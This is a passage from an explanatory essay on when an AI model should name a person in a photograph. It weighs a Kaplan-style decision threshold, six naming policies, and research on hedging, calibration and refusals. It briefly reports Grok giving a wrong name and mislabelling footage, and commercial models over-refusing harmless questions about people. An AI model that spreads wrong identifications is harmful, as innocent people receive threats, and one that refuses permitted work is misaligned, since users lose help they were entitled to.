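| Ronald Cotton | Witnesses' memories | Two juries | Only partly, after more than ten years in prison |
| Angela Lipps | A face search and a detective's comparison of photographs | Prosecutors and a judge | Only partly, after 163 days in jail and the loss of her home |
| Porcha Woodruff | A face search and a witness's choice | Detroit police | Only partly, after several hours in jail |
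| Steven Grove | Probably his likeness to a face that Grok had generated | Social media users | Reporters corrected the name, but he had received threats |
| "Edward Crabtree" | A fake news article | Grok and its users | Mostly, since Ahmed al Ahmed soon got the credit |
| Captain David Brown | A museum label | People researching the portrait | Yes, by correcting the label |

Courts do not always compensate people for these mistakes. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that Woodruff spent 10 hours in jail while eight months pregnant, and that a judge dismissed her suit.

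A wrong name does the most harm when it ties a living person to a crime and somebody can act on it before anyone checks. The fake article about Crabtree was worse evidence than the witnesses who identified Cotton, but it did less harm because it accused nobody of a crime. An assistant should therefore need more evidence when a wrong name could do more harm.

### Weighing a right name against a wrong one

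Suppose an assistant has found a possible name, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. Let *B* be the net benefit of giving a right name, meaning its value to the user minus any harm it does to the person in the picture. Let *H* be the harm of giving a wrong name. Both *B* and *H* are relative to giving no name.

On average, giving the name gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. The assistant should give it only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

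*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be at least 50% confident before it gives a name. If the harm is nine times the good, it should be at least 90% confident, and if the harm is 99 times the good, at least 99%.

If giving the correct name would do no net good, *B* is zero or negative and *pB* can never exceed (1 − *p*)*H*, so no amount of certainty justifies giving the name. For example, when a man asks for the name of a woman he has been following, a more accurate assistant is more dangerous to her because it is more likely to give him the right name.

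This rule comes from legal scholarship. In a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, John Kaplan argued that the proof a jury needs should depend on how bad each of its two possible mistakes would be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where P is the probability of guilt, Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. With *B* in place of Dg and *H* in place of Di, the two formulas are the same. If both mistakes are equally bad, the required probability is 50%, as in most civil suits, but it is far higher if convicting an innocent person is much worse.

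Legal scholars have never agreed on how to use the formula. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that others had greatly exaggerated how useful such methods are in court, and that the methods conflict with other important values. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, scholars still disagree after more than half a century about how good or bad each outcome of a trial is. Kaplan himself did not want judges to give jurors a figure such as 99.5%, partly because the right figure would vary with the crime and the defendant.

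These are good reasons to distrust an exact percentage, but a developer whose assistant answers questions about faces still can't avoid setting a threshold. The assistant will give names on some amount of evidence, whether or not anyone chose that amount.

An assistant also has more options than a court, which generally cannot hold someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence. An assistant can describe the picture, point to a printed name or ask the user a question. The user usually benefits from a name, but a wrong one harms a stranger, so a user who says he accepts the risk is mostly accepting it on someone else's behalf.

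### Four requests

The ratios in this table are judgments, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

| Request | Harm of a wrong name compared with benefit of a right one | Bar | Chance that the name is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator at a podium with her name on it | Twice | 67% | High, if the label is hers |
| An actor in a film still | Equal | 50% | Depends on the actor's fame |
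| A blind user's friend who has agreed to be recognized | Four times | 80% | About 95% |
| A man in shop surveillance footage | 99 times | 99% | About 47% |

The first request is easy to answer because the podium has a name label. The main risk is that the label was left over from the previous speaker, so the assistant should mention that the name comes from the label.

A wrong answer about the actor only briefly confuses the user, so any guess that is more likely right than wrong is worth giving. But if the still is sexually explicit, the picture may be fake, and even the right name could then harm the actor, so *B* may be negative.

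The figure for the blind user's friend comes from a rough calculation. Suppose her album stores fifty friends, and one in ten of the people who approach her is one of them. Suppose also that dedicated software recognizes a friend 95% of the time and makes a false match in 1 in 10,000 comparisons. Of every 1,000 people who approach, 100 would be friends, and the software would correctly name 95 of them. It would also compare each of the 900 strangers with all fifty faces, making 45,000 comparisons, and give about 4.5 strangers a friend's name. About 95% of the names would be right (95 ÷ 99.5).

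At those odds, giving the name is worthwhile if a mistake does less than about 21 times as much harm as a right name does good (95 ÷ 4.5). Greeting the wrong person at a party does far less harm than that. The harm might exceed the limit if she is deciding whether to open the front door at night, so she would be wise to listen for the friend's voice as well.

In the earlier example of a search through 10 million people, the top result was right 47% of the time. That is the figure that applies to the man in the shop, and the 99 in the table hardly matters here. At 47%, giving the name would be justified only if the harm of wrongly identifying a man as a thief were less than the benefit of correctly identifying one. Even at 83%, the figure for a system with far fewer false matches, the harm would have to be less than five times the benefit. Even a correct name would not show whether he stole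 anything.

### Rules that a company could set in advance

A company is unlikely to do these calculations for every picture. It could instead adopt one of six simpler policies, which would treat the four requests differently.

| Policy | Senator | Actor | Blind user's friend | Man in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never name anyone | No name | No name | No name | No name |
| Name only public figures | Name | Name, if famous enough | No name | A public figure's name, if he looks like one |
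| Name from context, not the face | Name | Name, if a caption or credits give it | Usually no name | No name, unless he wears a name tag |
| Offer hedged candidates | Name | Likely names | Likely names | Possible suspects |
| Name only enrolled, consenting contacts | No name | No name | Name | No name |
| Decide by purpose | Name | Name | Name | No name, if the assistant judges the purpose correctly |

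Anthropic's published rule for Claude is never to name anyone. This rule has the great advantage that users cannot persuade the assistant to break it with a good story. It also needs no estimate of *p*, and it gives the right result whenever *B* is negative. An assistant that follows it can still be of some use. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a user asks for a person's identity and personal details, and the model declines but offers to discuss the costume and setting. The model also speculates about which character the costume represents, so its description is not entirely reliable.

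The drawback of the policy is that it withholds names that would harm nobody. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pictures or descriptions of a person, animal, object or character, then asked about it in new pictures. They replaced every name with a meaningless placeholder, and most of the people came from film portraits, so a correct answer could not reveal a private person's identity. The commercial models, which included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, still tended to avoid questions about people. They recognized animals and objects slightly better than the openly available models did, but scored lower on people (68.9% against 74.3%). The study included only five commercial models, all now old, and their scores varied widely.

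An exception for public figures would restore the most harmless answers. But it would leave the lookalike problem described earlier, since a senator could be falsely accused if a shoplifter resembles her. It also wouldn't let the assistant name the blind user's friend, who isn't a public figure.

Naming people from context is easier to defend, because the assistant can show the user the caption or label. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), which covers naming things in photographs generally, uses two checks that could make this safer. A model first looks at an enlarged part of the picture to confirm that a detail is there. It then gets only a written description of that detail and must either give the name or answer "unknown". A description that includes a name printed on a podium should pass the second check, but "a man in a dark suit" should not.

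A developer could even keep the face out of the process. *Seeing Without Exposing* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing private details in a picture, including faces, with plausible substitutes and leaving the rest mostly unchanged. But a blind user who asked what her friend looked like would then get a description of an invented face.

Context can also reveal too much. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes research showing that AI models can infer where people are and how they live from innocuous pictures, and that clues from several pictures add up to a detailed profile. A school badge, a street sign and a runner's race number might each look harmless but together identify a child. Users also may not check a source that the assistant points to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers,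 and another in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

Like the small album described earlier, restricting names to enrolled contacts produces few false matches and requires everyone's consent. It helps the blind user most and leaves the senator and the actor unnamed. But consent can be coerced. A controlling husband could pressure his wife to enroll so that he can find her in other people's photographs. The service would need to let her withdraw without his knowledge and to work only with the user's live camera, not with pictures from the web.

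The test by Kim and colleagues gives another reason to use dedicated software for the matching. Models did worse when they learned a person or thing from two pictures (57.8% right) than from a one-sentence description (63.8%). Ten rounds of unrelated conversation lowered both scores by five to six points.

### What people do with a hedged name

An assistant can offer possible names and say how doubtful each one is. This is appealing because it is honest and lets the user decide what to do next. Its success depends on whether the assistant expresses doubt when a name is wrong and whether people act on that doubt.

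Wording clearly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". But a hedge that makes people reject every answer is no better than a refusal. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe the same work less favorably in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, reporting that people accepted fewer answers overall without becoming more accurate.

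Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment shows why it matters where hedges are placed. An AI model had to work out which of 24 similar-looking puzzle pieces a person meant, a task similar to identifying a face. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept the model's choice.

| What people saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
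|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

With the usual message, people could not tell right choices from wrong ones. The best hedges helped a great deal, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put them, and no assistant has those answers when a user asks about a stranger. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty led people to reject many more right choices and only slightly more wrong ones.

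In a separate test, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% when there were pieces similar to the right one, and the models often chose one of these lookalikes. Their reported uncertainty barely changed. If faces work the same way, an assistant will sound sure even when it has confused a person with a lookalike.

More detail about an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily help users. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with an AI's help. Marking the uncertainty of each word made people agree with the AI more often, while scoring the uncertainty of each step in its reasoning made them check outside sources less. Neither method reliably improved their answers.

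The plain description in the puzzle experiment is more promising, because it gave people something to check. An assistant can do the same for a name by stating its evidence. If it says "The name on his badge is Paul" instead of "I'm 70% sure this is Paul", the user can check the badge.

A hedge can also disappear after the conversation ends. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a news article through a chain of 100 AI calls, each relaying the important parts to the next. Hedges typically disappeared within a step or so. People's names lasted longer, and the town's name remained every time. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals. Hedges can also be lost when an assistant saves notes to its memory. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports that 55% of the memory notes that AI systems made from conversational hearsay lost the sign that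 the claim was doubtful, compared with 7% of notes from business email. An assistant that guessed at Paul Harker in March might recall him in June as the man in the video. The paper proposes storing the doubt in a separate labeled field.

People may be more careful than machines with uncertain information. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites an experiment in which listeners were less likely to repeat a hedged detail, though more likely to remember it. That offers some reassurance about casual stories, but after the Minneapolis shooting, a few people were enough to spread a name.

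Suggesting possible names, marked as uncertain, is therefore reasonable in the case of the actor, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can look up the cast. It is least suitable for the man in the shop, because a list of five names would put at least four innocent men under suspicion.

### Deciding by purpose

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives the best argument for letting an assistant consider why someone is asking. She argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from, so no piece of information is private or public in itself. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her drinking, but not her employer. To judge whether a disclosure is appropriate, one has to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what it is and on what terms it was shared.

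Parents at a school may all know a teacher's name, and an assistant that read it from a class photograph for one of them would follow the school's norms. If a stranger photographed her on a beach and asked who she was, giving her name would break the norms there.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to questions about where someone took a picture. It proposes steering a model toward an exact answer for a public landmark and a vaguer one for a private home. An assistant could answer questions about people similarly, giving a senator's full name but describing a cashier only as a member of staff.

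Of the six policies, only this one could handle all four requests well, because it is based on the factors that determine *B* and *H*. Its weakness is that the assistant has only a picture and a few sentences from the user, so it cannot see what the user sees at the beach or tell whether the user is lying. Some settings also have no established norms yet, such as the use of glasses that recognize faces.

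Naming someone can do more harm than good on average even when few of the people asking lie about their reasons. Suppose 100 people ask for the name of a woman on a train, all saying they want to return her wallet, but one is lying and is stalking her. If the right name is worth 1 unit to each honest user and giving it to the stalker does 200 units of harm, the average net benefit is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01. Since this is negative, the assistant should not name her to anybody, however sure it is of who she is. The honest users can give the wallet to the station staff.

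An assistant should give little weight to a user's stated purpose when a lie would be dangerous. It can rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as a friend's enrollment in a photo album. A harmful stated purpose is still a good reason to refuse, because a user who writes that he wants to find a woman and frighten her has no reason to make that up.

Combining two of the simpler policies gives nearly the same result without relying on the user's word. An assistant that named people from context and recognized enrolled contacts would name the senator, the friend and often the actor. It would also need a rule against naming a private person in a picture of apparent wrongdoing, even from a name tag, unless the police or an established news organization had already linked that person to that picture.

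### Estimating the chance of being right

The rule depends on *p*, which an assistant estimates poorly. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence changed when researchers varied parts of its reasoning. The model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to make its confidence more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which describes that training, found that confident mistakes came mainly from details the model had misperceived or imagined.

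Published error rates vary too much with the pictures tested to settle how much evidence an assistant needs. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the best model had an error rate of about 5% on one set of faces and 29% on another. Both rates were measured at the settings where false matches and misses were equally common, and a developer who estimated *p* from the first set would be badly wrong about the second.

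Developers should measure *p* for each kind of evidence instead of relying on the assistant's stated confidence. They can collect a thousand pictures of labeled podiums and count how often the label names the speaker, then count how often the assistant correctly identifies enrolled friends in poor light. A rough figure is often enough. Whether a face match from a blurred shop video is right 20% or 60% of the time, the rate is far below any sensible threshold for calling a man a thief.

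### One mistake in a million conversations

An assistant talks to far more people than any witness does. If users uploaded a million shop videos a year and the assistant named one person in each, with a 99% chance of being right, it would give about 10,000 wrong names a year. Those mistakes might be worth accepting if the threshold were set correctly, but a company should consider the total number of mistakes as well as the percentage when it decides.

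A model's mistakes are also correlated. It may give the same wrong name to everyone who uploads the same still, whereas ten witnesses who misjudge a blurred face may well pick different people, or nobody. A thousand strangers acting on that name can drive a man from his home, even if one could not. *H* should therefore include the effect of other users getting the same answer, which raises the evidence required most for pictures that are spreading quickly.

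Correcting the assistant in one conversation may not help in the next. After the Bondi Beach attack, Grok also described footage of the scene as a tropical cyclone and acknowledged the mistake only after a user pressed it, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Using a digital fingerprint of the picture, as suggested earlier for defamation complaints, would stop the assistant from giving the wrong name to any user.

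### Where people go after a refusal

Even a justified refusal has a downside, because the user may turn to a face search engine or a less careful assistant. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate answers to general questions. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them less accurate than true ones. Refusals did not make people trust the AI's other answers more. Training an assistant to please users therefore risks teaching it to guess rather than refuse.

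Refusing can still be better than answering even if some people then turn to another tool. If an answer would do net harm and three in ten of the people refused go elsewhere, refusing is worse only if the other tool does more than three times as much net harm per user as the assistant would have done. Many people who ask out of curiosity will not bother to look further, though a determined stalker probably will.

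An assistant can also give useful information when it refuses. It could tell the shopkeeper that a face match would not establish who the man is, and advise saving the original recording for the police. Nahar and colleagues found that a short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when the AI refused 2 of 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused 4 of 18. An assistant that refuses to name a senator at a labeled podium may therefore make its users less willing to accept a refusal about the man in the shop.
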